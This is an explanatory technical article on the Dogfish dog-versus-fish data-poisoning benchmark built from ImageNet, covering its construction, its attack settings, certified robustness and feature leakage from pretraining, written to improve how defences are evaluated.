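# Dogfish and other poisoning benchmarks built from ImageNet classes: how they are constructed and what they can test

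## Data poisoning, frozen feature extractors and what a defence test measures

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters a machine-learning system's training examples so that the trained model makes mistakes. The attacker often doesn't need to break in. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that opening a user account is enough when a system trains on what its users submit. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists several documented cases. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after less than a day of poisonous conversation with Twitter users, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter.

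Researchers need common tasks to test the many defences they have proposed. One is Dogfish, in which a classifier learns to tell dogs from fish, with 1,800 photographs for training and 600 for testing. Two design choices affect every result on it: the photographs come from ImageNet, and a network trained beforehand converts them into numerical features before the part of training that the attacker can influence.

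### ImageNet and its many dogs

ImageNet takes its labels from WordNet, a database of English words. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into a synset (short for "synonym set") and arranges the synsets from general to specific. For example, "car" and "automobile" share a synset, and "chair" sits under "furniture" (Hardt and Recht, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). By August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

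When practitioners say "ImageNet", though, they usually mean a much smaller set fixed in 2012 by the organisers of a yearly recognition contest. It has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 images per class. The organisers chose the classes so that none is an ancestor of another in the hierarchy. Because individual breeds are included, "dog" cannot be one of the 1,000. Making a dog class requires gathering everything below the "dog" synset.

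ImageNet has many dog classes. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 of its classes with dog breeds to see whether algorithms could make fine distinctions. Russakovsky and colleagues count 120 breeds, while Hardt and Recht count 118, leaving out wolves, foxes and wild dogs. Wen, Lekkala and colleagues (2022), in *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?*, grouped the classes with WordNet and got 116 dog classes and only 8 cat classes. The dog classes had 145,273 training images, about 11% of the whole training set. *BREEDS* (2020), a benchmark made by regrouping ImageNet classes, reports that WordNet's own dog branch is 25 times the size of its cat branch. The small disagreements over the number of dog classes matter to anyone who wants to remove every dog before training a network, because they must first decide which classes count as dogs.

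### Training only the last layer

An image classification network passes an image through many layers, and only the last one assigns a class. The layer before it outputs a list of numbers, called the image's features. With the last layer removed and the rest kept fixed, the network is a feature extractor, a function h that turns an image x into its features h(x). Inception v3, the network used in the earliest Dogfish attacks, produces 2,048 features per image.

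Last-layer training fits a new, simple classifier on top. For two classes it predicts

sign(w·h(x) + b).

The linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and uses the sign of the result to choose the class, for example plus for dog and minus for fish. This draws a flat boundary between the two groups in feature space. *MetaPoison* (2020), which presents a later attack, describes this arrangement in the earlier Dogfish experiments. Because the feature extractor h is frozen, poisoned examples can change only the weights w and the constant b.

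Practitioners use the setup because it takes little compute. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* that people with limited budgets increasingly take a ready-made extractor and train only a linear layer on their own small labelled dataset. Researchers save even more compute, because a poisoning experiment requires repeated retraining. For example, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) retrained a dog-against-fish classifier 1,099 times in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, once for each test image they attacked.

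The mathematics is also much friendlier than that of a full network. A common choice is to pick w and b to minimise the hinge loss, which for an image with label y (+1 or −1) is

max(0, 1 − y(w·h(x) + b)).

The loss is zero when the image is far enough on the correct side of the boundary, and grows steadily as the image moves to the wrong side. It is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of w and b, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. If the classifier gets worse after poisoning, bad luck in training is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

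The attacker must still choose the poison that maximises the test error of the classifier that minimises the training loss on the poisoned data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, call this nested problem intractable to solve exactly. But convexity allows proofs about it, and Steinhardt and colleagues use it to put upper and lower bounds on the worst training loss an attacker can cause. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, replace the hinge loss with squared error, which makes the classifier's output for a new image a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights depend only on the images, so one can calculate how a changed label affects the output.

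The setup assumes that the extractor can be trusted, an assumption Lu and colleagues make explicitly. But Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 poisoning papers, that users typically download pretrained models from sources they have no reason to trust. Results on a frozen network may also not hold when the whole network is trained. When Shafahi and colleagues trained only the last layer, a single poisoned image rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average. When they trained every layer of a different network, 50 poisoned images hardly rotated the boundary, because the lower layers adjusted to accommodate them.

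### Three attacks and a budget

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes training labels but not the images, for example by labelling some dogs as fish. The attacker may want to cause more errors overall or one particular error. Cinà and colleagues report that random flips can be far less effective than the best choice of flips, and that finding the best choice is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Rosenfeld and colleagues defend against an especially demanding version, in which the attacker may choose a different set of flips for each test image.

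An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the error over the whole test set, and its success is measured by that rise. The attacker usually adds new training points, choosing both image and label. The rise in error means little unless the restrictions on those points are known. Lu and colleagues added poison equal to 3% of the training set and cut accuracy by 29.54% when the extractor had been trained on the same dataset, and by 39.35% when it had been trained on a different one. But the poisoned images looked nothing like real photographs, so an outlier filter (a defence that discards unusual training points before training) could easily remove them. When the researchers forced the poison to resemble real photographs, the same attack cut accuracy by only 2.50% and 4.40% respectively.

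A single-image attack succeeds if the classifier gets one chosen test image wrong. The literature calls this a targeted attack, a confusing name beside "target classes", which here means the classes the task asks the classifier to tell apart, dog and fish. Shafahi and colleagues add one dog photograph, altered too slightly for a person to notice, whose features nearly match those of the chosen fish. Its label, "dog", is correct. Training pulls the boundary around to put the altered dog on the dog side, and the fish goes with it. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2% on average, from 99.5%, so a defender who watched only the total would see nothing. Researchers mostly study this attack with correct labels because, as NIST explains, an attacker who controls the labels has an easy job: insert examples with the wrong label and let the model learn it. (Backdoor attacks, which need a trigger pattern in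 the test image as well, are a separate family.)

The poisoning budget is how many training points the attacker may add or change, given as a count or as a share of the training set. Dogfish has 1,800 clean training images, so a 3% budget is 54 images, and the single altered dog image is less than 0.1%. Koh and colleagues keep to 3% or less, arguing that real attackers may control only a small part of the data. Attacks with the same budget can still differ, because flipping 54 labels removes 54 correct examples, whereas adding 54 points leaves all the clean ones in place.

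### What the attacker knows

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) classifies attackers by how much they know. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the training data, the test data, the model and the training procedure. A "training-only" attacker lacks the test data, and a "training-data-only" attacker has only the training set.

Tests of defences tend to give the attacker a lot of knowledge. The attacker in Koh and colleagues sees the clean training data and the test set and knows how the defender trains. Steinhardt and colleagues also assume full knowledge of the clean data and the defence, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails as soon as somebody works out the secret. Shafahi and colleagues instead assume an attacker who knows the network and its weights but not the training data. This is quite realistic with a frozen extractor, since many people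 download the same few public networks.

### Ceilings and floors

Suppose a defended classifier gets 92 of 100 test images right after clean training, and an attacker may flip ten training labels. For each of the 92 images, a tester searches for the ten most damaging flips and retrains the classifier with them. If this causes 20 of the images to be misclassified, the empirical robust accuracy is 72%, the share of test images still classified correctly under the attacks tried. The 20 failures are certain, but a better search might find flips that cause errors on some of the other 72 images, so 72% is an upper bound on the true robustness.

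Now suppose a mathematical argument proves that the classifier gets 55 of the images right and that no choice of ten flips changes those predictions. This certified accuracy of 55% is a lower bound. The true robust accuracy is between 55% and 72%, with 17 images unresolved. Without any change to the classifier, a stronger attack might break nine of them and lower the upper bound to 63%, or a tighter proof might raise the lower bound to 60%.

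The tester in this example could use different flips for each image, but an indiscriminate attacker must use one poisoned training set for all 100. The 55% floor still holds against that attacker. The 72% ceiling does not, because the 20 successful attacks may together need more flips than the budget allows.

Stronger attacks do lower the ceiling in practice. Koh and colleagues found that none of the existing attacks they tried could get past the outlier filters in their study, so the filters would have seemed safe if testing had stopped there. They then designed attacks to evade the filters and, with 3% poison, raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24%. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that their own attacks on undefended models were rudimentary and that better ones would lower the ceiling.

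A certified floor on robustness holds only for the defence and assumptions used in its proof. Steinhardt and colleagues bound error and loss instead of robustness, so their attack gives the lower figure and their certificate the upper one. They tested an outlier filter that knew the true centre of each class, on the task of telling handwritten ones from sevens. Their attacks never pushed the error above 4%, even with 30% poison, and the certificate put the worst case at 7%. The certificate is approximate and assumes that training and test error stay close and that the filter does little harm to the clean data. The 7% bound also applies only to a filter that could not be deployed, because a real filter has to estimate the centres from data that includes the poison. Against a filter that did so, the error reached 40%.

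### Whose robustness is it?

A defence benchmark should above all show how much of the measured robustness comes from the defence and how much from the data and the features. The same experiments show why this is hard to tell from a single score. The idealised filter that held the error on handwritten digits to 4% let just 3% poison raise the error on film reviews from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to the two digits forming well-separated groups, while the reviews have many irrelevant features in which an attacker can hide poison.

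A dog-versus-fish classifier might be easy to defend, especially if the feature extractor has already learned both classes from clean images that the attacker could not touch. A weak defence would then score well, and an undefended classifier might too. To separate the effect of the defence from that of the features, a tester has to run the same attack on the same features with the defence switched off, and then run the same defence on different features. It also helps to know what a useless classifier would score. Rosenfeld and colleagues include in their plots a classifier that gives the same answer to every image. On a balanced two-class task, it has a certified accuracy of 50% however many labels are flipped.

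## How the Dogfish images were chosen and why the name covers several benchmarks

Dogfish began as a by-product of Koh and Liang's (2017) research on explaining predictions, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They wanted to trace a classifier's decision back to the training examples behind it, and they extracted a small set of dog and fish photographs from ImageNet to try this out. They first compared two classifiers. One mostly matched a fish to training pictures with similar pixels. The other was a linear classifier on top of a frozen network, and some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were photographs of dogs. Koh and Liang then reused the images for a poisoning attack.

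Their paper calls the task "dog vs. fish", but their data files have "dogfish" in the name, and Steinhardt and colleagues used that as the dataset's name in the same year. Nobody seems to have set out to build a standard benchmark, which may be why the documentation has gaps.

### From photographs to 2,048 numbers

The paper reports using 900 training images per class, 600 test images, and the Inception v3 network with the weights that come with Keras, a software library for neural networks. Most of the other details come from one of the researchers' working notebooks, available on notebook.community as *ICML poisoned dogfish Copy2*.

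The test images are split equally, 300 per class. Every photograph becomes a square of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, scaled to run from −1 to 1. Inception v3 turns these 268,203 numbers into 2,048 features, which the researchers save to a file with the labels. They then fit a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability for each class. Training minimises the average of

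log(1 + exp(−y w·h(x)))

over the 1,800 training images, plus a small penalty on large weights. This loss behaves much like the hinge loss but is smooth and never quite reaches zero. The classifier has exactly 2,048 parameters, one weight per feature, so it lacks the constant b that linear classifiers usually have.

The trained classifier gets all 1,800 training images right. In the notebook, it also gets 592 of the 600 test images right, and at least six of its eight errors are fish that it classified as dogs. The paper reports 591 correct test images, and a small variation in settings or software could explain the difference. The instructions for the released code, copied at science.ecosyste.ms, list the versions the researchers tested (Keras 2.0.4 and TensorFlow 1.1.0) and direct readers to the CodaLab site for the data.

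Neither the paper nor the notebook explains how the researchers picked the 1,200 dog and 1,200 fish photographs. ImageNet files photographs under general synsets as well as specific ones, so the dogs could be pictures filed directly under "dog" or a mixture of breeds. Rosenfeld and colleagues, who used the task in 2020, write of "the ImageNet dog and fish synsets", which could mean either. Anyone rebuilding the task today can define the two groups precisely. The robustness library's *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet* explains how to merge contest classes under a broad WordNet synset, and the identifiers are n02084071 for dog and n02512053 for fish. This method comes from another project, though, and Koh and Liang may have used a different one.

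### Had the network already seen these photographs?

Inception v3 was trained on the training images of ImageNet's 1,000-class contest. The paper and the notebooks do not establish whether the Dogfish photographs are among them. If so, the network had already been trained on every Dogfish photograph with its correct label, including the 600 that are supposed to be new at test time. Otherwise, the dog and fish photographs in its training data were all different ones.

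At least a third of the 1,200 fish images in Dogfish must come from outside the contest's validation images, which its organisers keep out of training. Luccioni and Rolnick, in *Bugs in the Data*, examined 13,450 validation images from 269 wild-animal classes, which is 50 per class. Only 16 of the contest's classes are fish, so the validation images include about 800 fish. The remaining fish in Dogfish could be contest training images, or they could come from the much larger part of ImageNet that the contest left out. Someone with the original files could find out which by comparing them with the contest's training images.

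If Inception v3 trained on the test photographs, it had an unfair advantage on them, and the clean accuracy of 98.5% is less trustworthy. The larger problem remains either way, because Inception v3 had already learned about dogs and fish from thousands of correctly labelled pictures. Koh and Liang also tested their classifier on 30 photographs of Koh's own dog, which are presumably not in ImageNet. According to a second notebook on notebook.community, it classified all 30 correctly before poisoning. One dog is a tiny sample, but the result is consistent with a network that recognises dogs in general.

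The original Dogfish therefore has feature leakage, meaning that the feature extractor learns about the target classes from clean pretraining data that the attacker cannot change. Koh and Liang did not remove dogs and fish before pretraining. They had little reason to, because they were studying how single training images influence a prediction.

### One name, several datasets

Later researchers kept the name and the 1,800 training images but changed much of the rest.

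| Version | Feature extractor | Pretrained on dogs and fish? | Form of the poison | Training / test images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | Inception v3 | Yes | Altered images | 1,800 / 600 | 98.5% |
| Koh and Liang, photographs of one dog | Inception v3 | Yes | One altered image | 1,800 / 30 | 100% |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Inception v3, same features | Yes | Added feature vectors | 1,800 / 600 in the shared files | About 99% |
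| Shafahi and colleagues | Inception v3 | Yes | One added image | 1,800 / 1,099 | 99.5% |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, main version | ResNet-50, then compression | No | Flipped labels | 1,800 / 600 | At least 81.3% |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, second version | Features of small image patches | No pretraining | Flipped labels | 1,800 / 600 | Shown in a plot |

The largest change to Dogfish came in 2020. Rosenfeld and colleagues present it as a benchmark taken from the two 2017 papers, but their scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because they used different features. They trained their own extractor, a ResNet-50, after deleting every image labelled dog or fish from the ImageNet training set. This held-out-class pretraining was meant to give the classifier useful visual features that were not specific to either class. They then compressed the features with principal component analysis,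 which replaces a long list of numbers with a shorter list of combinations that keep most of the variation. They did this because their method assumes fewer features than training images, and a ResNet-50 normally produces 2,048.

They plot clean accuracy but don't state it in the text. It must be at least 81.3%, because their classifier provably gets that share of test images right even after 23 label flips. The second version needs no pretrained network. It learns simple features from 16-by-16-pixel patches without labels, since 1,800 photographs are too few to train a deep network that way.

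We can't tell from the 81.3% whether the 2020 defence is better or worse than that of Steinhardt and colleagues, who certified that an idealised filter keeps the error on Dogfish below 10%. The older result is about nine points better, but its classifier used features from a network that already knew both classes. Its attacker also had to damage the whole test set with one batch of added points, whereas the attacker in 2020 could choose new flips for every test image.

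Even versions of Dogfish that share an extractor can differ. Shafahi and colleagues describe their network and dataset as identical to those of Koh and Liang, but they have 1,099 test images, while the original has 600. They selected 900 training images per class and then removed every test image that also appeared in the training set, which left 698 dog and 401 fish test images. Without this step, the same picture could be both the poison and the image under attack, which would make the attack trivial.

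With that mixture, a classifier that always answers "dog" scores 63.5%, compared with 50% on the balanced test set. The mixture also favours a classifier that makes most of its mistakes on fish, but this explains little of the difference in clean accuracy. If the notebook's other two misclassified images were dogs, applying its error rates to 698 dogs and 401 fish would raise accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, and the gap is 0.8. Different photographs, a different training procedure or chance must explain the rest.

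*MetaPoison* changes the design more radically by training its default victim, a six-layer network, from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten classes. A Dogfish experiment that trained from scratch would have no feature leakage, because there would be no pretraining. However, the network would have to learn everything about images from 1,800 examples, so its clean accuracy should be well below that of a linear classifier on Inception features. Some of the error measured after poisoning would therefore have been present before it.

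### Why dogs and fish, and what to do with a picture of both

Koh and Liang chose dogs and fish "to provide a stark contrast between the classes". Leftover output in their notebook lists ten class probabilities for each picture, which suggests that they also tried a task with ten classes, so they may have had other animals to choose from.

The contrast between dogs and fish makes a successful attack more striking. If a poisoned image made a classifier mistake one breed of terrier for another, the result would be less impressive, because the classifier might have confused them anyway. Clean accuracy near 99% also leaves few errors that could be mistaken for effects of the attack. The labels are easy to check. Luccioni and Rolnick found that 12% of the wild-animal images they examined were mislabeled, but many of these errors probably involve similar species, and confusing two species of fish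 doesn't make the label "fish" wrong.

The same contrast makes the test too easy for a defence, as it did with the handwritten ones and sevens. Two kinds of fish, for example, would make a harder test, but clean accuracy would be lower and the labels more doubtful.

One training photograph contains both a dog and a fish and has the label "fish". The classifier gives that label a probability of 77%, the lowest confidence for any training image in the version with Koh's dog. The next lowest is 90%, and most are close to 100%.

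Doubtful images like this have an outsized effect on training. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test image would change if one training image counted for slightly more or less. For logistic regression, the size of the effect is proportional to

(1 − p)(1 − p′) · |h(x′)·H⁻¹h(x)|,

where x is the training image, x′ the test image, and p and p′ the probabilities that the classifier gives to their correct labels. The matrix H describes how firmly the training data as a whole hold the weights in place. An image with p near 1 has almost no influence, because the classifier already fits it. For the ambiguous photograph 1 − p is 0.23, against 0.10 for the next most doubtful image. Other things being equal, it has more than twice the influence. Koh and Liang used it for exactly this reason when they attacked many photographs of the dog at once.

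An outlier filter might miss the photograph, because in the second notebook it is 13.0 units from the centre of the fish class in feature space, and the average fish is 12.9 units away. Only its distance from the centre of the dog class, 11.6 units, shows that it is unusual.

Deleting images that show both a dog and a fish makes the labels cleaner, but real collections contain such images and attackers can exploit them. A sensible compromise is to keep and list them, then run the test with and without them. If the result changes a lot, it depends on a few unusual photographs. These images are less useful in the test set, because a classifier that answers "dog" to one of them has not really made a mistake.

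### Equal classes and few images

Equal numbers of dogs and fish make accuracy easy to interpret, because neither class dominates the total. They also make the benchmark less realistic. Classes in spam or medical datasets are rarely equal in size, and a small class may be easier to poison because each bad example is a larger share of it.

Balancing the task also doesn't balance the extractor's training data. The contest's 16 fish classes can have at most 20,800 training images, so Inception v3 was trained on about seven times as many dog images as fish images. This might be why most of the eight errors in the notebook are on fish images, though eight is far too few to tell.

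Dogfish is small mainly because of computing time. Koh and Liang retrained the classifier after every step of their attack, with 100 steps for each of 591 test images. That is about 59,000 rounds of training before they tried altering more than one training image at a time. This is feasible with 1,800 examples and a linear classifier.

Dogfish has 1,800 training images, fewer than the 2,048 features used to represent each one. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a classifier with more weights than training examples can fit every example perfectly, including the poison, as long as no image appears twice. With a larger training set, the classifier would have to trade off fitting the poisoned example against fitting the clean ones, and Koh and Liang expect attacks to become harder as the number of training examples grows. The success of a single poisoned image on Dogfish is therefore partly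 due to the ratio of images to features. Compressing the features, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did, also changes this ratio, which is another reason not to compare scores across versions.

### Stored features or stored images

A Dogfish dataset can consist of photographs or of the features that a network computed from them. Features are far more convenient, partly because they are smaller. At four bytes per number, the features of all 2,400 images take up about 20 megabytes, and the scaled images about 2.6 gigabytes. Everyone who downloads the features also starts from the same numbers, whatever version of Keras they have. Steinhardt and colleagues could run their experiments on the features from the earlier paper without handling the photographs.

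Steinhardt and colleagues, however, let the attacker place a poisoned point anywhere in feature space that the outlier filter allows, even if no photograph could produce those 2,048 numbers. Real attackers may lack this freedom, and the paper acknowledges ignoring that constraint for simplicity. This does not invalidate a certificate, because a bound that covers every possible feature vector also covers those from real images. A successful attack is harder to interpret, since it may be impossible to carry out with a camera or an image editor.

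Storing images lets a tester limit how much an attacker changes the pixels, but even a strict limit can allow large changes in the features. Koh and Liang report that their alterations moved an image by less than 1% of the typical distance to its class centre in pixel space, but by about the full typical distance in feature space. In the second notebook, the altered photograph of the dog and fish moves 11.1 units in feature space, although no colour value changes by more than half a step on the scale from 0 to 255.

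Koh and Liang required every altered image to round to the same whole-number colour values as the original, so saving one as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the poison. The attack works only if the training system accepts unrounded numbers, which an attacker who uploads photographs to a website could not normally supply. A benchmark meant to represent that attacker should store poisoned images as ordinary 8-bit files and compute the features from those.

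The greatest disadvantage of a features-only dataset is that nobody can recompute the features with a different extractor. The 2,048 numbers for each image already reflect what Inception v3 learned about dogs and fish, and no later processing can show how well the classifier would have done without that knowledge. Rosenfeld and colleagues needed the photographs to compute features with a network that had never been trained on either class. Duplicates and ambiguous pictures are also much easier to find in photographs than in lists of numbers.

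It is best to publish both the images and their extracted features, along with the ImageNet file name of every photograph and the exact weights of the extractor. Testers can then retrain quickly on the features and go back to the images when they need to check something. Koh and Liang, for example, recomputed the features of their altered photograph from the image, confirmed that they matched the stored ones exactly, and then retrained on the image itself to make sure that the attack still worked.

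## Removing the target classes before pretraining

Rosenfeld and colleagues dealt with feature leakage by pretraining a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, without ImageNet's dog and fish classes. They then froze the network and used principal component analysis (PCA) to compress its features for each Dogfish photograph to five numbers. The final classifier therefore fits five weights to 1,800 labelled examples, whereas Koh and Liang's classifier fitted 2,048 weights.

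A label-flipping attacker can affect only the last of these steps, because neither the ResNet-50 nor PCA uses the Dogfish labels. The robustness proof requires the weight of each training label to depend only on the features. If the extractor had also learned from the Dogfish labels, a flipped label would change the features and therefore the weights, and the proof would no longer cover the attack. An attacker who can add or alter images could also distort PCA if the tester fits it on the training set.

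### How much of ImageNet this deletes

Rosenfeld and colleagues do not list the deleted classes, but the WordNet hierarchy suggests which ones they were. Of the 1,000 contest classes, 118 fall under "dog" and 16 under "fish", so removing both groups deletes 134 classes and leaves 866. In the usual numbering, given in the Ultralytics class list and starting with tench as class 0, the fish are classes 0 to 6 and 389 to 397, and the dogs are 151 to 268.

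Removing the 118 dog classes and 16 fish classes deletes about 158,000 to 169,000 images, or 12% to 13% of the training set. This estimate is based on class sizes and assumes that the 118 dog classes include the 116 that Wen and colleagues counted. The other two bring the dog images to between 146,737 and 147,873, and the fish classes have between 11,712 and 20,800.

Removing dogs from the pretraining data requires removing every breed. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* that removing a single breed might make a negligible difference, because ImageNet has more than 100 others that are largely redundant with it.

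Rosenfeld and colleagues used the same method on MNIST, whose training set has 60,000 images of handwritten digits. To tell ones from sevens, they trained a small network on the other eight digits and used it to turn each image of a one or seven into 50 features. This kept 13,007 images, or 22% of the training set, out of pretraining. The method requires classes outside the task, and there were none when they classified all ten digits. For that task they used 30 features from independent component analysis, which finds patterns in the pixels without using labels.

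### Why clean labels in pretraining matter

A defender with an ordinary ImageNet network can classify Dogfish images without using any of the 1,800 training labels. The network's original last layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 classes, so the defender can add up the probabilities for the dog breeds and for the fish, then choose the larger total. This classifier would probably be very accurate. Its certified accuracy would also equal its clean accuracy for any number of label flips, because it never uses the labels that the attacker can flip.

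A defence that ignored the Dogfish training set and used the pretrained network's own class predictions would beat every real defence on the benchmark. All of its robustness would come from the roughly 160,000 correct dog and fish labels in the pretraining data, about 90 times as many as in the Dogfish training set. A classifier trained on the network's features also gets some benefit from these labels, though it is harder to tell how much. In a label-flipping test, the defender is supposed to learn which pictures show dogs only from the 1,800 training labels.

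If the Dogfish photographs are in the pretraining data, the extractor has already learned the correct label of any picture whose label the attacker flips. A defender who had both the pretraining data and the Dogfish training set could look for pictures that are labeled differently in the two.

A certificate remains valid despite leakage, because the proof by Rosenfeld and colleagues holds for any features that do not depend on the labels under attack. This includes features from the ordinary Inception network. With that network, however, some of the certified accuracy would come from labels that the attacker was not allowed to change, so not all of it could be attributed to the defence.

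### Three leakage channels

The extractor can learn about dogs and fish from their labels, their images, and closely related classes. It helps to distinguish these sources because some pretraining methods remove only one of them.

Labels are the most direct channel. A network that must tell 118 breeds apart has to develop features that respond to dogs. Jain and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining classes by training 7,540 networks on ImageNet, each with a random selection of classes removed. They then used the networks for other tasks and calculated

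influence of class C on image t = average score on t with C in pretraining − average score on t without C.

The score is the probability that the final classifier gives to the image's correct label. One of the tasks was CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include frogs and horses. With frozen extractors, the ImageNet classes that helped most on CIFAR-10 included "tailed frog" and "sorrel horse". Removing the most helpful classes reduced accuracy far more than removing random ones. The experiments measured ordinary accuracy rather than resistance to poisoning, but they are good evidence that much of an extractor's usefulness on a task comes from pretraining classes that match the task.

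Networks also retain information about individual labelled pictures. According to *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025), some of ImageNet's validation images have copies in its training set. Under the looser of two definitions of a copy, 812 of these images have the same label as their copy, and a ResNet-50 classified 96% of them correctly, 15 percentage points more than for images without a copy. Another 868 have a different label from their copy, and the network classified 31% of them correctly, 50 points less than for images without a copy. Some of this drop is probably because the pictures are ambiguous, since a clear picture is less likely to end up with two labels. The results come from the network's original last layer, so they do not show how much a new classifier on the same features would benefit from the copies.

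The images can leak information about the target classes even without labels. Contrastive learning, a common way to pretrain without labels, trains the network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture, such as two different crops, and different features to different pictures. Pretraining this way on all of ImageNet would withhold the labels but still show the network about 148,000 pictures of dogs. The choice of pictures also contains information, because people collected them class by class.

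Lu and colleagues come close to testing the image channel. In one experiment they pretrained a network on CIFAR-10 without labels, then trained a linear classifier on the same images with labels. In another they pretrained on ImageNet without labels, then trained the classifier on CIFAR-10. Their attack did more damage in the second experiment. Seeing the images beforehand may have protected the classifier in the first, but other differences between the experiments could also explain the result. The first used a ResNet-18 with 512 features and the second a ResNet-50 with 2,048, and the contrastive methods and image sizes also differed.

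A network pretrained without the target classes can still learn useful features for them from related classes, and even from unrelated ones. Jain and colleagues found that the ImageNet classes that helped most with CIFAR-10's birds included ostriches and bustards, which are also birds. "Starfish" and "rapeseed" helped with some images too, although CIFAR-10 has no class for either. Those images had the shape of a starfish or the yellow-green of a rapeseed field.

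### What removal leaves behind

Removing the 118 dog classes leaves wolves, foxes, coyotes and wild dogs such as the dingo. These animals make up 11 ImageNet classes, with between 8,000 and 14,300 training images in total, at least four times as many as in the entire Dogfish training set. Cats also remain, and they share fur, ears and four legs with dogs.

The fish have no such close relatives among the remaining classes. The nearest substitutes are animals such as killer whales, grey whales and dugongs, which resemble fish mainly in shape and surroundings. The held-out extractor may therefore still represent dogs much better than fish, even though far more dog images were removed from its pretraining data.

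Backgrounds are another problem, because many fish photographs show water and most dog photographs do not. Even with the target classes removed, a network can learn to recognise water from whales, boats and coral reefs, and a linear classifier can then use that feature to separate many of the Dogfish images without recognising a fish. A tester could check for this by scoring unusual pictures separately, such as dogs swimming and fish on a kitchen counter.

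Some dogs and fish also remain in the pretraining data under other labels. ImageNet has a "muzzle" class and a "dogsled" class, whose pictures usually include dogs, and fish can appear in pictures of coral reefs and sea anemones. Labelling errors leave more of them in the data. Luccioni and Rolnick found many overlapping or ill-defined classes among ImageNet's wild animals, and a husky labelled as a wolf, for example, would not be removed. The network learns what dogs look like from such pictures, even though they aren't labelled as dogs.

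Removing the target classes also does not test the assumption that the extractor can be trusted. More than 1.1 million pretraining images remain, and an attacker who could poison the wolf images among them might damage the features for dogs without changing any Dogfish labels.

### Checking the features instead of assuming

Rosenfeld and colleagues state that their network "had no features specific to either class", but they do not measure this. The network had no training target called "dog" or "fish", but wolves and whales were still in the data, so it could easily have features that respond strongly to one class and hardly at all to the other.

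A quick test is to classify the Dogfish images with the held-out network, again without using the Dogfish labels. A tester can add up the probabilities that the network's original 866-output last layer assigns to wolves, foxes and cats, and compare the total with that for whales and other sea animals. The image is called a dog if the first total is larger and a fish if the second is. Accuracy near 50% would suggest that related classes provide little information for telling dogs from fish, at least when used this simply. Accuracy of 90% would mean that the network could nearly solve the task without any dog or fish labels, and that removing those classes had achieved less than it seemed to.

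To measure leakage, a tester has to pretrain again and compare the same task with and without its classes in the pretraining data. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) tries to judge leakage without doing this. It tests an ImageNet-pretrained encoder on ImageNet images and acknowledges that leakage is possible. The paper argues that the effect is limited, because two classes the encoder had seen, "jeep" and one of ImageNet's "crane" classes, gave worse results than the classes of CIFAR-10. But those two classes may just be harder than the CIFAR-10 ones.

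That comparison is still flawed because deleting 134 classes also leaves the network with fewer images and fewer distinctions to learn, and either could make its features worse. *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (Huh, Agrawal and Efros, 2016) examines separately how the number of examples and the number of classes affect ImageNet features. A tester therefore needs a control network that loses the same number of other classes.

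| Pretraining run | Classes kept | Dogs and fish included? | Why run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | Yes | Gives the score with full leakage |
| 134 random other classes removed | 866 | Yes | Shows the cost of a smaller pretraining set |
| Dogs and fish removed | 866 | No | Gives the held-out score |
| Dogs, fish and the 11 wild relatives of dogs removed | 855 | No | Shows how much the relatives contribute |

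The estimate of leakage from the target classes is then

robust accuracy with random classes removed − robust accuracy with dogs and fish removed.

Suppose the first three runs gave 90%, 88% and 80%. A simple comparison of the first and third would put the effect of leakage at ten points. The random control shows that two of those points come from having less pretraining data in general, which leaves eight for the dogs and fish. (These numbers are invented, since nobody seems to have published this set of runs for Dogfish.)

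The random control should use several draws of classes. Jain and colleagues found that some ImageNet classes are harmful for a given task, and that removing the most harmful ones raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.2% to 83.6%. A draw that happens to remove harmful classes could therefore make the control look better than the full dataset. The tester should also match the number of images as well as the number of classes, and repeat every run with different starting weights.

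The size of the effect is also hard to predict. Jain and colleagues tried pretraining on only the ImageNet classes relevant to a task. Accuracy at identifying birds fell from 38.4% to 26.7%, so the unrelated classes had clearly been useful, but accuracy at identifying pets rose from 83.4% to 87.2%. Dogs may be unusual because ImageNet has so many of them. But telling a dog from a fish is much easier than telling two breeds apart, and general features might be enough.

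Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, made the closest published comparison. They pretrained networks on CIFAR-10, used them as frozen feature extractors to tell trucks from ships, and attacked the linear classifier. When they repeated the experiment with every truck and ship removed from pretraining, the pattern was broadly the same: better extractors went with less damage. They did not run a version with random classes removed. CIFAR-10's car class also stayed in the pretraining data, so the networks were still trained on images of something very like a truck.

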